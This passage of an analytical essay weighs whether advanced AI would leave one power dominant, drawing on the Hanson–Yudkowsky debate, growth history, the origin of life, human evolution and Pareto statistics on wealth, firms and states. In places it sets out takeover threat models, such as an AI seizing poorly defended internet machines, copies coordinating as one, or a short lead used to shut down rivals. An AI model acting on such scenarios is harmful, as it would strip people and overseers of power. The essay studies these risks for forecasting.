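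Hanson later attributed jumps in growth mainly to the sharing of useful changes. He thinks that natural selection first spread these changes through reproduction, and that culture then let people copy what worked for others. Farming may have connected distant groups by making populations denser and more settled, which led to long-distance trade, travel and conquest. For industry, he guesses that the cause was the rise of science, in which networks of experts exchanged techniques. He calls the explanation for farming plausible but hardly sure, and the one for industry the least certain of the four.

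One of his readers objected that natural selection and culture also create innovations, because copying introduces variations and selection picks among them. If the jumps came partly from better ways to invent things, there is less reason to expect the next one to spread its benefits. Even a jump that came from better sharing could favour one group. Suppose a company runs a million copies of an AI, and each copy can immediately use whatever the others learn. The company would have an extremely good way to share innovations and could keep outsiders from using it.

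### UberTool and Engelbart

In November 2008, in his debate with Yudkowsky, Hanson asked readers to imagine a company called UberTool. The company plans to find a set of tools that are useful for improving each other, then use each improved tool to build better versions of the others, selling almost nothing in the meantime. It will reveal itself only when its costs are low enough for it to enter and dominate most industries. Hanson asked what evidence would persuade an investor that the plan had even a tiny chance of working.

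He thought the computer pioneer Douglas Engelbart had come closest to trying it. In 1962 Engelbart proposed using computers to build tools that would help people build better tools. He assembled a skilled team, and in 1968 they showed a thousand computer professionals the mouse, video conferencing and linked documents. But Engelbart lost most of his funding in the early 1970s, and the team broke up. Although the team had some of the century's most important ideas about computers, it did not become radically productive, even at improving its own tools.

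Hanson doubted that a few more insights would have made much difference, even if Engelbart had travelled forward in time and seen modern software. Most tools also need thousands of small improvements, which usually come from a large community of builders and users. He knew of small teams that had suddenly gained disproportionate power, but none that had done so by rapidly improving a set of tools.

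Yudkowsky found it "flabbergasting" to compare Engelbart's mouse with an AI that improves itself. Better software left the minds of Engelbart's team as they were, whereas an improvement to such an AI would change the mind that designs the next improvement. Engelbart's failure is good evidence that having the right ideas early is not enough. It is weaker evidence about a firm whose tools could make the thousands of small improvements themselves, because that firm might not need a community of outside users.

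### What makes success unequal

On 16 November 2008, Hanson listed factors that affect how far the best competitor gets ahead of the others, using lawnmowers and mobile phones as examples. These factors plausibly affect the lead among AI firms today as follows.

| Factor | Hanson's reasoning | AI firms today |
|---|---|---|
| Differences in resources | Unequal resources produce unequal results | More unequal: few firms can afford the largest training runs |
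| Cumulative advantage | Earlier wins make later wins easier | More unequal: a good model brings in money for the next |
| Grabbing first | The first to seize a resource gains if it is cheap to take and defend | Weak so far: firms have to buy chips and electricity |
| Number of competitors | With more competitors, the best is less far ahead of the second but further ahead of the average | Mixed: a handful of firms lead, and many follow |
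| Effort before results | Results differ more after longer or costlier work | Mixed: training is costly, but frequent releases let rivals respond |
| Lumpy design | Results differ more when a few choices decide quality | Disputed |
| Interdependence | If firms need inputs from each other, suppliers share in the winner's gains | More equal: most firms rely on outside chip makers |
| Leaks of information | Others copy the best | More equal: researchers publish and change jobs |
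| Shared standards | Common designs make leaks easier to use | More equal: most leading models have similar designs |
| Legal barriers | Law can stop firms from sharing methods or inputs | More unequal: trade secrets and limits on chip exports |
| Anti-trust | Society can prevent a few from winning too much | More equal, if authorities act in time |
| Sharing deals | Firms that own parts of each other mind less if others win, and share more information | Mixed: investors often back several firms |
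| Density of niches | Competitors can all survive if each has its own niche | Mixed: general models compete for the same work, but some users need local or private ones |
| Sensitivity to quality | Demand may or may not depend strongly on quality | More unequal where customers can switch easily |
| Network effects | Users may prefer whatever others use, regardless of quality | Fairly weak: a chatbot is useful even if nobody else has it |

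Hanson gave the factors no weights, so counting how many fall on each side is of little use. Several that favour equality also depend on the same conditions. If a firm stopped publishing, released no models and made its own chips, it would leak less information, depend less on other firms and give rivals less chance to respond.

Yudkowsky accepted the factors and added more. One was how differently competitors are built. At present this favours equality among firms, because they train similar models. Another, which he called recursivity, was how quickly a competitor's output becomes an input to its own improvement. Recursivity favours inequality if firms' best models speed up their research. He thought these two factors, together with cumulative advantage, explained why human brains took over and Engelbart did not. Hanson was not sure he understood recursivity, and he did not see why AIs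 would have more cumulative advantage than human teams with good tools.

Yudkowsky also pointed out that several parties can use the same good design, but not the same computers. An AI that took over all the poorly defended machines on the internet might defend them against other AIs. Grabbing resources first, which Hanson had discussed, would then be a very strong factor instead of a weak one.

He expected competitors to share more information when they have similar values and care less about being first to a single great prize. By this reasoning, Engelbart was more likely to share the mouse with other scientists than rival AI projects are to cooperate. It also suggests that AI firms today will share less if they come to believe that the first to succeed will win everything. Yudkowsky listed further factors that other people emphasise. Binding agreements to share the proceeds would make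 the outcome more equal, and so would a lack of ambition among competitors. A winner might also split into several independent groups.

### Few cases and uncertain data

Hanson's claim that gains have become more equal is based on three or four transitions. If the size of the first group's gain had nothing to do with the date, the gains would still decline in order one time in six with three transitions, and one time in 24 with four. The pattern is therefore some evidence for his claim, but Hanson noticed it after looking at the cases, and he did not measure the gain the same way each time. He used share of metabolism for the first multicellular organisms and number of descendants for Western Europe. One reader objected that multicellular organisms never dominated life as a whole, only the small part of it that people find interesting.

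Garfinkel (2020), in *Does Economic History Point Toward a Singularity?*, examined several sets of data on growth before modern times and judged most of them extremely unreliable. As far as he could tell, the population estimates for 10,000 to 400 BC in a classic paper by the economist Michael Kremer came from a single speculative paragraph in a much older book. Hanson's doubling time for farmers has the same problem, because it relies on data from De Long, who used the same estimates as Kremer for early farming. There may be no better data. *How have global population and GDP per capita changed over human history* (2023), from the website of the book *What We Owe the Future*, found only two attempts, including De Long's, to estimate long-run world growth using methods close to best practice.

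Garfinkel mainly tested a different theory, that the growth rate has risen in proportion to the size of the economy since farming began, and found very little support for it. A single change in growth around the industrial revolution fits the data at least as well. *A note on historical economic growth*, on the blog Cold Takes, observes that a history of separate growth modes would raise the question of whether another jump is possible. But if only the industrial jump is well documented, one example isn't enough to estimate the usual size of such jumps.

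A commenter on Garfinkel's post argued that a model with three separate curves should fit the data much better than one in which growth speeds up smoothly, because it has more adjustable numbers, but that it fits growth since 1500 terribly. He preferred smooth acceleration, which Roodman (2020) modelled in detail in *On the probability distribution of long-term changes in the growth rate*. In simplified form, Roodman's growth rate equals s·yᴮ plus random shocks and a term for gains and losses from outside, where y is world output and s is a constant. If B is zero, growth is steady apart from those shocks. If B is positive, a larger economy grows faster, and output eventually becomes infinite. Roodman estimated B at 0.55, and in his median case output becomes infinite in 2047.

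He reads the infinity as a sign that the world economy is less stable than the last two centuries suggest, not as a literal forecast. He thinks output could collapse or greatly increase, with AI the most plausible cause of an increase. On his graph of the long trend, farming and industry become "gentle undulations". If he is right, Hanson's separate transitions are bumps in one continuous process, and there are no clear-cut cases to count.

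These criticisms weaken the forecast of a two-week doubling time more than they weaken the claim about sharing. Hanson's estimate that earlier inhabitants supplied half or more of the later population in farming regions does not depend on how fast world output grew in 3000 BC. The historical record can therefore support a rough view of how farming spread, even if it is a poor guide to the speed of the next jump.

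### Displaced foragers and colonised peoples

A sudden jump in world growth may be a sign of unequal gains. The commenter on Garfinkel's post suggested that such jumps appear in the world total when a small group that has been growing much faster than everyone else becomes large enough to affect it. Hanson similarly describes a new sector that keeps growing at its own rate inside the old economy until it dominates. The world total would look the same whether the new sector consisted of thousands of firms in many countries or of one firm.

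Farming also shows that people can survive a transition that ends their way of life. In Hanson's account, local populations kept a large share of the descendants because they took up farming. Firms and states could protect themselves in a similar way by adopting AI, but most people could not if AI did their work better and more cheaply. In his IEEE Spectrum article, Hanson expected wages to fall too low for most people to live on if machines could do every job. The wealth of people who owned land and businesses would grow about as fast as the economy. In this respect AI would resemble farming, which replaced foraging, more than industry, which raised the value of much existing work.

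The industrial revolution looks less equal when measured by power instead of descendants, as a reader objected in a comment on Hanson's 2008 post. Colonial conquest is the obvious example, since a few Western European states came to rule much of the world. In a paper on AI and inequality, the Oxford economist Carvalho calls colonialism's cultural devastation of indigenous societies the closest precedent for a process he fears. He warns that without suitable measures, AI would cause far greater inequality than any so far.

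Yet the colonial powers were rivals, and none ruled the others for long, so no single party took control through industry. That precedent supports a forecast that several AI powers would hold each other in check, but it gives much less reason to think that people without such AI would keep any power.

### When the causes change

Yudkowsky's main objection was that a trend is only as reliable as the causes behind it. In *The Weak Inside View*, a post from his debate with Hanson, he argued that when those causes change, past results stop being a guide. He thought the best we can do then is reason about the new causes and draw loose conclusions where the evidence strongly favors one side.

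He illustrated this with Moore's law, the steady improvement of computer chips. In 2008 he would not have bet against someone who extended the trend to 2015. But the trend was the work of human engineers, whose brains all ran at about the same speed. If minds that ran a million times faster took over, he argued, progress ought to speed up, regardless of the past trend. He also asked whether the causes of Hanson's past jumps were still at work. House prices, he pointed out, had risen for a long time and then fallen without any comparable change in their causes.

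Hanson replied that everything is new at some point, and that people always understand new things through concepts formed from old ones. A hammer, for example, can be compared with other objects by weight, price or ability to conduct electricity, and which comparison is useful depends on the question. For AI, he preferred the concepts that economists had tested on growth. Yudkowsky answered that knowing which comparison is useful requires reasoning about causes. One can predict that hemlock will kill Socrates from the fact that it killed other people, or from what it does to nerves and muscles, but only the second method would work for a poison that nobody had ever taken.

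Hanson gave a probability of between a quarter and a half that the growth trend would not continue roughly as before. He also put the chance of a sudden takeover by a single hand-coded AI at less than 1 percent. Together, these estimates imply that he gave such a takeover at most a 2 to 4 percent chance even if the trend failed, so his low estimate depended on more than the growth record.

Yudkowsky's example of faster minds supports a forecast of faster progress, but doesn't show who would benefit. If every firm had such minds at the same time, power could stay as divided as before. The most relevant causes here are those Hanson gave for increasingly equal gains, especially the spread of information and dependence between groups. A reader of *Outside View of Singularity* argued that AI would weaken the first of these. Competitors can usually learn how a farming method or a machine works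 by examining it, but a company can keep an AI's code on its own servers and show customers only the answers. Even robots sold to the public could carry the code in tamper-proof hardware. Rivals may still learn a great deal from published research, former employees and the answers themselves. If they do so within a few doublings, Hanson's pattern could hold for AI too.

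## The origin of life and the rise of humans

Hanson's pattern of increasingly equal gains holds only if rivals can learn from the leader. Forecasters who expect one AI to take control usually cite two older events in which the losers learned little or nothing. First, molecules that copied themselves gave rise to all life on Earth. Much later, one species of ape came to dominate every other large animal. Yudkowsky thinks self-improving AI resembles these events more than it resembles the rise of farming or industry.

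### New ways of finding good designs

Yudkowsky supports this view in posts from the 2008 debate, which he and Hanson collected. He treats both evolution and human thought as optimisation, a search that finds rare, useful designs among a vast number of useless ones. For example, randomly rearranging a car's parts would almost never produce something that could carry a passenger.

In Yudkowsky's account, nothing in the universe searched in this way for the first nine billion years after the Big Bang. A star that burned unusually long did not pass on its traits to other stars. Then a molecule, or a cycle of chemicals, began to copy itself, sometimes with errors. A few of the faulty copies were better at copying themselves, so they became more common and produced variations of their own. Yudkowsky calls this the first world takeover, because everything alive now descends from "a small handful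 of atoms". There was no other search process to share improvements with.

Natural selection is slow, however. *Intelligence Explosion Microeconomics* (Yudkowsky 2013) gives the standard formulas. A new gene that raises its bearers' fitness by a fraction s has about a 2s chance of spreading through the whole population, and takes about 2 ln(N)/s generations to do so, where N is the population size. With an advantage of 3 percent and a population of 500,000, the gene has a 6 percent chance of spreading and needs about 875 generations, or some 22,000 years for humans. A programmer, by contrast, can design a machine with a hundred interdependent parts in an afternoon, and language lets others build on the result.

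Farming changed much less about the search. It supported perhaps a hundred times as many people, and its surpluses fed specialists, but human brains stayed much the same. Yudkowsky said he had not thought of farming when he was considering major innovations. He argued that an AI able to redesign itself would be the first searcher that could improve every part of its own search method.

Hanson tried to test Yudkowsky's theory against history. If changes in the method of search matter most, they should coincide with the largest jumps in growth. Yet the arrival of humans, farming and industry each raised growth by a similar factor. Yudkowsky replied that growth is a poor measure of better design. Wolves that use 10 percent more energy to hunt 20 percent better may replace the old wolves and still end up fewer in number, because the supply of rabbits is limited. That reply is reasonable, but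 it removes the easiest way to check his theory. Hanson could not see how anyone could be confident in concepts without connecting them to some data.

It is also unclear which events belong in the class. Yudkowsky counted sex and science as smaller changes to the method of search, and thought it a matter of taste whether to count the first cells. Organisms that reproduce without sex are still widespread, and peoples copied science from one another. So even under his scheme, a better method of search does not always leave one lineage in control.

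### What a common ancestor shows

Biologists have strong evidence that all known cells share an ancestor. *The nature of the last universal common ancestor* (Moody, Álvarez-Carretero and colleagues, 2024) cites the shared genetic code, the rules by which cells translate genes into proteins. Cells also share a molecule that carries energy, ATP, and the machinery that builds proteins.

The last universal common ancestor, or LUCA, is the most recent ancestor of all these cells. Moody and colleagues used genes that had duplicated before LUCA to estimate that it lived about 4.2 billion years ago. They inferred that it had about 2,600 proteins, roughly as many as a modern bacterium. LUCA was therefore far more complex than the first replicator. It lived in an established ecosystem, and the other lineages of its time have no known living descendants.

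This is the best evidence in the first case for a unipolar outcome, since one lineage outlasted all its competitors. But a common ancestor can also result from luck. Suppose ten equally good lineages compete for a fixed supply of food, and chance determines which grow and which shrink. Eventually nine will die out, and every survivor will descend from the tenth, even though the tenth never had an advantage. *Some Problems in Proving the Existence of the Universal Common Ancestor* makes the same point, that the survival of one form of life does not imply that it was superior.

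There may not even have been a contest between separate forms of life. *The Cosmic Zoo* offers three explanations for the chemistry that all life shares:

- The first form of life consumed the organic matter from which a second could have arisen.
- Life arose several times, and each form converged on the chemistry that worked best.
- Life arose through an extremely unlikely event, and its chemistry has stayed fixed ever since.

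Only the first explanation describes something like an AI seizing resources before its rivals can. If the third is correct, there may never have been an independent rival, whereas a leading AI project would have several. Hanson thought it more likely than not that life began before the Earth formed. In that case, our common ancestry might mean only that one kind of life reached this planet.

The evidence doesn't show a fast takeover either. The impact that formed the Moon, about 4.5 billion years ago, would have sterilised the planet. If life began here after that, it had roughly 300 million years to produce LUCA. Nobody knows how long LUCA's competitors survived afterwards. Westall (2025) notes in *What the earliest evidence for life tells us about the early evolution* that no record remains of the environment in which life emerged.

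### Genes from vanished rivals

LUCA's competitors may have passed some of their genes to its descendants. Microbes can take up genes from unrelated organisms, a process called horizontal gene transfer. *Ancient horizontal gene transfer and the last common ancestors* (Fournier, Andam and Gogarten, 2015) argues that LUCA's descendants acquired genes this way from lineages that had branched off before LUCA.

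One example from Fournier and colleagues is an enzyme that lets a few microbes build proteins with pyrrolysine, an amino acid that most organisms do not use. The enzyme branches off so early on the family tree of related enzymes that it seems older than LUCA, yet only a few scattered groups have it. They suggest that it evolved in an ancient lineage, now possibly extinct, and passed from there to the ancestors of these microbes, but they say the hypothesis needs further tests.

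Gene transfer also changes what we can infer from the shared genetic code. A cell can use a foreign gene only if it translates genes by the same rules as the donor. Fournier and colleagues therefore think the universal code was probably both a product of gene exchange and a condition for it. On this view, a common code let early organisms use each other's innovations. *Looking for the Last Universal Common Ancestor (LUCA)* reports that some researchers picture LUCA as a population that mixed its genes, while others picture it as the one species that survived.

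Hanson accepts that our form of life seems to have eliminated every trace of any other, which fits his view that gains are most unequal when competitors cannot share information. If Fournier and colleagues are right, the origin of life fits that view less neatly than he supposed, because competitors were already sharing some information, and a few of the rivals' innovations survived even though the rivals did not. But transfers of single genes over millions of years are a very weak form of sharing, so Hanson could still be right about what happens when competitors can copy each other quickly.

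### The fate of other human species

The oldest fossils usually assigned to our species, *Homo sapiens*, are about 300,000 years old. Several other human species were alive then or later. Neanderthals lived in Europe and western Asia, Denisovans lived further east, and a very small species lived on the Indonesian island of Flores. Neanderthals disappeared about 40,000 years ago, and today only *Homo sapiens* remains.

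Our ancestors also had children with some of these people. Most people with ancestry from outside Africa have about 1 to 2 percent Neanderthal DNA, and some peoples of Oceania have a few percent from Denisovans as well. Researchers still disagree about how far violence, competition for food, climate, disease and absorption into larger groups explain the Neanderthals' disappearance.

Neanderthals are a better comparison for a rival AI project than chimpanzees, because they made sophisticated tools and had brains about as large as ours. Their disappearance suggests that a modest advantage can be enough to displace a near equal. But the process took thousands of years, and if small Neanderthal groups partly merged into larger groups of modern humans, it was more like a very unequal merger than a conquest.

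Human power over other animals also developed slowly. Our species existed for more than 250,000 years before anyone farmed. In the discussion of the forum post *Humans, chimpanzees and other animals*, one participant quotes the writer David Chapman, who argues that for hundreds of thousands of years humans were no more powerful than chimpanzees. Another participant thinks this underestimates early humans, who already depended on cooking and other skills they had to learn from each other.

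Both views fit the idea that humans rose because of culture. Humans could pass on what they learned, so each generation started with more knowledge than the last. In *Chimps, Humans, and AI*, Vinding (2020) calls this a change from zero to one that cannot happen again. Chimpanzees had no symbolic language and no technology that improved from one generation to the next. Humans have both, so AI cannot surpass us the way we surpassed chimpanzees.

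AI could still be better than humans at passing on knowledge, since a trained system can be copied in minutes while a human expert needs decades of training. That is a difference of degree, and it is unclear whether it could have the same effect as first gaining the ability to pass on knowledge. Vinding's argument shows that the comparison with chimpanzees does not settle this question.

### Why chimpanzees fell behind

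In *Surprised by Brains*, a dialogue from the 2008 debate, Yudkowsky imagines two observers who have never seen intelligence discussing the first humans. The sceptic expects chimpanzees to keep up, reasoning that they share 95 percent of their genome with humans and so should be 95 percent as good at trading ideas. The sceptic also cites comparative advantage, the economic principle that two parties can gain from trade even if one is worse at everything. The other observer replies that a chimpanzee can offer nothing in return that is worth the effort of explaining an idea to it.

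The sceptic turned out to be wrong, and Hanson offered a reason in *How is this not a surface analogy?*, a comment thread on the dialogue. Genes rarely cross from one species to another, so when early humans acquired a better brain, chimpanzees could not get it. The improvement could spread only as humans themselves spread. People, however, can imitate each other, and Hanson asked what would stop AIs from doing the same.

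Yudkowsky answered that a human could not install an improved brain algorithm, even if AIs traded such improvements among themselves. This is a strong reason to expect humans to fall behind, but it does not explain why a second AI would fall behind the first. Hanson asked him that again.

Yudkowsky gave a fuller answer in 2013. He agreed that our ancestors had pulled ahead because their genetic improvements did not spread to chimpanzees, but he noted that countries are different. China's economy was growing by about 8 percent a year, compared with about 3 percent for Australia's, because China could cheaply import knowledge that others had produced.

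Yudkowsky then described two extreme possibilities for AI. In one, a few secretive projects build systems so different that none can use another's improvements, and the leader's gains grow so quickly near the end that a seven-day lead is enough to shut down every competitor. In the other, many similar AIs trade improvements freely, and those that fall behind catch up. He leaned towards the first, mostly because he expected self-improvement to bring very large returns. But he took the second more seriously than he had before, because open-source chess programs had advanced faster by sharing their algorithms.

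The chimpanzee case supports a forecast about humans and AI better than one about rival AIs, because another company's computers can probably run an AI's software, while human brains cannot.

### A wider set of cases

The 75 percent that Laplace's rule gives for this pair means little, because two cases are a small sample and Yudkowsky did not choose them at random. In the comments on his dialogue, he wrote that he was "very carefully picking which analogies to make", using knowledge that the analogies did not contain. He mainly wanted readers to appreciate how surprising intelligence would have seemed beforehand. As one reader pointed out, this shows that radical change is possible but not that it is probable.

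A second kind of selection arises because if intelligence never evolves on a planet, nobody is there to notice. This makes the origin of life and intelligence look more likely than it may have been. But it does not explain why only one human species survived, since a planet with two would also have had observers.

A fairer method is to start with organisms that had some new or greater ability and then ask what happened to their rivals. *Humans, chimpanzees and other animals* notes that chimpanzees live alongside lions and leopards, less intelligent animals that sometimes kill them. Its author knows of no general pattern in which the smartest animal in an area controls the others. Outcomes vary just as much in some other cases.

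| Newcomers | Rivals or prey | What happened | Did the newcomers act as one? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Complex cells, as in plants and animals | Bacteria | Bacteria are still abundant | No |
| Ants and other social insects | Solitary insects | Most insect species are still solitary | Only within a colony |
| Toothed whales, which have large brains | Sharks | Both still hunt in the same seas | Only within a group |
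| Brown tree snakes on Guam | Native forest birds | Most of the bird species disappeared from the island | No |
| *Homo sapiens* | Other human species | All disappeared, and some left genes | No |

Older kinds of organism can also remain strong competitors. The biologist George Williams, whom Yudkowsky quotes, observed that fishery biologists greatly fear archaic fishes such as lampreys and bowfins because they compete so well. Invasive species sometimes destroy native species, as on Guam, but many introduced species live alongside them.

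Yudkowsky could object that, of these newcomers, only humans had a new way of finding designs. He also notes that millions of species are poisonous and none has driven out the rest by having far better poison, yet a single species dominates in intelligence. He takes this as evidence that improvements in intelligence keep bringing benefits as they accumulate. This is a good reason to treat intelligence as an unusual ability, but humans are still the only example.

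The wider set of cases suggests that the outcome depends on whether the two sides compete for the same things. Bacteria live in many places and ways that complex cells do not, while Neanderthals hunted many of the same animals as our ancestors. AI companies that sell similar systems to the same customers are more like Neanderthals and our ancestors. This makes it more likely that one will displace the others, unless they can copy each other or find separate markets.

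### Displacing outsiders and ruling as one

Even where displacement was complete, no single agent took control. Yudkowsky himself wrote that evolution took over the world, not the first replicator, which has few if any copies left. The replicator's descendants have been in conflict as far back as biologists can trace. Moody and colleagues infer that LUCA had an early immune system, which fits the idea that cells were already fighting viruses. The humans who replaced the Neanderthals lived in many separate bands, and their descendants formed states that fought each other.

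Neither the origin of life nor the rise of humans produced a singleton in Bostrom's sense, because nobody could make decisions for the winning side as a whole. Both are precedents for a world in which AIs leave humans with almost nothing but keep competing among themselves. A forecaster who predicts a single ruler needs a further reason to think that the winners would act together.

Yudkowsky suggests in a footnote to *Intelligence Explosion Microeconomics* that humans have selfish preferences and group conflicts because of how they evolved. The members of an insect colony share a genetic future, as do the cells of a brain, and neither group seems to have similar trouble working together. Copies of one AI might be more like a colony than like a human population. If so, the fact that life has never had a single ruler is weak evidence that AIs won't have one. But ant colonies often fight their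 neighbours, so unity among one company's AIs would not by itself unite them with other companies' AIs.

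## How wealth, revenue and national power are shared

Matthew Barnett, who writes about the economics of AI, uses figures on fortunes, firms and states to argue that no single AI is likely to start out dominant. There are many more of these cases to study than transitions such as the rise of farming. New figures on them also come out every year, whereas the evidence about most of those transitions is thin.

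### Barnett's argument

In an outline he posted online for criticism, Barnett proposes predicting how AI agents will share power by looking at how individuals share wealth, businesses share revenue and nations share power. In most such cases the shares roughly follow a Pareto distribution, in which a few holders have a great deal and most have little. Yet it seems rare for one holder to have more than about 80 percent. He concludes that, before considering the details of AI, we should think it unlikely that one unified agent could easily take over the world.

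He expected critics to reply that AIs would merge or side with their copies. He answered that the AIs' ability to coordinate would grow gradually, so people would see power concentrating and could respond. Still, he noted that revolutions have happened, and he put the chance of a catastrophic AI takeover in the next 50 years at perhaps 10 percent.

But Barnett had to choose this reference class. One reader asked why it should not also include the power of different species, since humans dominate the other large animals.

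### The Pareto distribution

The economist Vilfredo Pareto plotted the fraction of people whose wealth exceeded each amount. Above some minimum m, the fraction with more than w is roughly (m/w)^α. If α is 1, doubling w halves the fraction. A smaller α means greater inequality.

Most familiar measurements, such as height, vary far less than city populations. Newman notes in *Power laws, Pareto distributions and Zipf's law* that the tallest man on record was only 4.8 times as tall as the shortest, while the largest American city has at least 150,000 times as many people as the smallest town.

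Under Pareto's formula, the richest fraction p of people own a share p^(1−1/α) of the wealth. The 80/20 rule, by which a fifth of the people own four-fifths of the wealth, is the case where α is about 1.16. *On the Statistical Physics of Wealth Distribution* (2025) notes that no other value of α produces it. The rule describes the combined share of a very large group, so it doesn't show how often one holder has 80 percent.

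To find the share of a single holder, it helps to rank them. In a group of N, a fraction r/N has at least as much as the holder of rank r. Setting r/N equal to (m/w)^α gives w = m(N/r)^(1/α), so wealth falls as rank to the power s, where s = 1/α. If s is 1, the second holder has half as much as the first and the third has a third as much. The first holder's share of the total is

1 / (1 + 1/2ˢ + 1/3ˢ + … + 1/Nˢ).

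| Number of holders | Top share if s = 1 | Top share if s = 2 | Top share if s = 2.8 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 67% | 80% | 87% |
| 3 | 55% | 73% | 84% |
| 10 | 34% | 65% | 81% |
| 100 | 19% | 61% | 80% |
| Very many | close to 0 | 61% | 80% |

With many holders, one of them reaches 80 percent only when s is about 2.8, where the leader is seven times as large as the runner-up. Measured values of s are much lower. Newman's exponent of 2.1 for the richest Americans describes the density of fortunes, so α is about 1.1 and s is about 0.9. *Do Pareto-Zipf and Gibrat laws hold true?* reports α between 0.89 and 1.0 for the sizes of French and British firms, which puts s between 1.0 and 1.13. These figures support Barnett's claim that one holder among many will rarely dominate.

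The result is much less secure when there are few holders. The formula also gives only typical shares, and chance can produce an outlier. In a random sample from a Pareto distribution, the largest member is more than x times the size of the second with probability x^(−α). If α is 1 and there are only two holders, there is a one-in-four chance that the larger has over 80 percent, since that requires only a fourfold lead. Whether Barnett's argument holds for AI therefore depends on what one counts as a holder, millions of running systems or a handful of leading projects.

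### Present shares

UBS's *Global Wealth Report 2026* (2026) covers 56 markets with over 92 percent of the world's personal wealth. Its figures add up to about 518 trillion dollars at the end of 2025, spread over 3.8 billion adults. Bloomberg's *Musk’s Fortune Soars Above $600 Billion on New SpaceX Valuation* (2025) put the wealth of the richest person, Elon Musk, at almost 638 billion dollars that December, which is about 0.12 percent of the 518 trillion.

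Elon Musk's fortune has since grown to a trillion dollars again, Burleigh reported in October (*Elon Musk is a trillionaire again*, 2026). MarketWatch's *Elon Musk is now richer than any American ever* (2026) found that it was larger relative to the country's output than any other American fortune had been, including John D. Rockefeller's. But a trillion dollars is only 0.2 percent of the end-2025 total.

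Amazon had the highest revenue of any firm in 2025, at 716.9 billion dollars. That was 1.7 percent of the combined revenue of the world's 500 largest companies, which Fortune (2026) puts at 43.1 trillion dollars. Amazon's share of the revenue of all firms would be lower.

Nations are more unequal in economic output. Voronoi's *The $128 Trillion Global Economy* (2026), which uses International Monetary Fund forecasts, puts 2026 output at $32.64 trillion for the United States (25.5 percent of the world total) and $21.55 trillion for China (17 percent). Together with Germany and Japan, they produce about half of the world total.

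| Largest holder | Group | Measured share | Share if s were 1 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Elon Musk, December 2025 | 3.8 billion adults | 0.12% | 4.4% |
| Amazon, 2025 | 500 largest companies | 1.7% | 15% |
| United States, 2026 | About 190 countries | 25.5% | 17% |

None of these shares is close to 80 percent, which supports Barnett's main claim. But the simple rule with s = 1 overestimates Musk's share by a factor of more than thirty and Amazon's by a factor of nine, and it underestimates the United States' share.

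The error for Amazon arises because the largest companies are closer in size than the pattern among smaller firms would suggest. If s were 1, the tenth-largest company would have a tenth of the leader's revenue, but China National Petroleum, in tenth place, has 56 percent of Amazon's. Perhaps something makes it hard for very large companies to keep growing. Smaller firms fit the rule well. *The Social Architecture of Capitalism* describes a study in which Robert Axtell found that American firms followed it closely from 1988 to 1997, even though many firms appeared and disappeared.

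Even for wealth, no single exponent fits. According to UBS, the richest 1.5 percent of adults own 48 percent of the wealth, which implies an s of 0.83. The richest 16.8 percent own 87 percent, which implies 0.92. *Statistical Laws in Complex Systems* (2024) warns against trusting such laws more than the data justify, and notes that people once took Pareto's law to mean that trying to change the distribution of wealth was pointless or against human nature.

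The leader can also change with the measure. The United States has a quarter of world output at market exchange rates and 35.7 percent of the personal wealth in UBS's sample. But China has the largest economy when output is adjusted for local prices, and StatisticsTimes' *Projected World GDP Ranking* (2026) puts its lead at 11.7 trillion international dollars. None of these figures measures military strength.

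### When one holder takes everything

A Pareto distribution arises under particular conditions, and changing them can produce a single dominant holder. *Oligarchy as a Phase Transition* (Boghosian, Devitt-Lee and colleagues, 2015) analyses a simple model of this. People trade in pairs, and a fair coin decides which of the two gains a fixed fraction of the poorer person's wealth at the other's expense.

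The poorer person tends to lose money over time even though the coin is fair. Suppose that person has $10 and the stake is 10 percent of their wealth. A win takes them to $11, and a loss then takes them down to $9.90. They also end up with $9.90 if they lose first. The richer person risks a much smaller share of their wealth each time and can survive a longer run of bad luck. Boghosian and colleagues had already proved that, without redistribution, one person ends up with everything.

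Adding some redistribution gives a stable distribution of wealth that looks much like Pareto's law over a wide range. The researchers then tilted the coin towards the richer person. As long as this advantage stays below the rate of redistribution, many people share the wealth. Once it is higher, one person holds a sizeable fraction of all wealth and everyone else shares the rest. A follow-up, *The Growth of Oligarchy in a Yard-Sale Model of Asset Exchange* (2016), found that this oligarchy is stable above the threshold and unstable below it. In the related model of *Wealth Condensation in Pareto Macro-Economies*, one person can come to own a finite fraction of all wealth once the total passes a critical level.

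These models leave out production, and AI companies do not grow by betting against each other. Still, the threshold is a problem for Barnett's argument. If a better model earns money that buys a still better one, the leader has something like a coin weighted in its favor. Taxes, leaks and copying counteract that advantage, as redistribution does in the model. Today's figures come from economies in which these counteracting forces have been strong enough to offset such advantages. If AI greatly increases the leader's advantage, those figures may be a poor guide to what comes next.

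### Monopolies, company rule and states

Within a single market, one firm often has a share of more than 80 percent. Standard Oil refined about 90 percent of American oil in the 1880s. Microsoft's Windows ran on more than 90 percent of personal computers around 2000. In 2024 an American court found that Google, which handled about 90 percent of the country's web searches, had illegally maintained a monopoly.

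Each of these firms dominated one product in an economy that made millions of others. When people began to use phones for much of what they had done on computers, Microsoft kept most of its old market but lost its hold on computing as a whole. A forecaster will find many monopolies when counting single markets but almost none when counting whole economies.

AI could make this distinction less important. Carvalho points out that AI is a general-purpose technology and will be an input to many kinds of mental work, so the leading companies could control a large part of the world's mental work. Suppose that AI did 60 percent of the world's work and one company supplied 90 percent of that AI work. A monopoly in one market would then mean that the company's systems did 54 percent of all work.

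Some firms have gone further and ruled territory. The English East India Company began as a trading firm in 1600, gained the right to collect taxes in Bengal in 1765, and had an army of roughly 200,000 men by the early nineteenth century. It governed much of India with only a small share of the world's wealth. But it held its charter from the more powerful British state, which supervised it more and more closely and took over its territories in 1858.

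States are the largest exception to Barnett's rule. The sociologist Max Weber defined a state by its successful claim to a monopoly of legitimate force within its territory. Most of the world's nearly 200 states come close to this, apart from those in civil war or with powerful militias. So in most countries one organisation has well over 80 percent of the armed power, even if it has far less of the wealth. The world has no such organisation. Whether a single ruler seems normal or unprecedented therefore depends on whether the cases are countries or the whole world. The global case is the one that matters for a singleton, but the national cases show that equal or Pareto-like shares of force are not a general rule.

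### What limits the size of firms

Economists usually say that competition, the law and the costs of running a very large organisation stop any one firm from absorbing the whole economy. Each of these might restrain an AI less than it restrains a human firm.

Large organisations suffer from diseconomies of scale, meaning their costs per unit rise as they grow. If each manager supervises seven people, a firm with about 800,000 front-line workers needs seven layers of managers. If each layer passes on 90 percent of what it hears, the top learns less than half of what the bottom knows. Managers also have their own careers to protect. Copies of one AI might read the same records directly and need not compete for promotion, so diseconomies of scale could be much weaker for them. Some would remain, because copies working on a shared project still have to divide the work, wait for each other's results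 and catch mistakes that they may all be prone to make.

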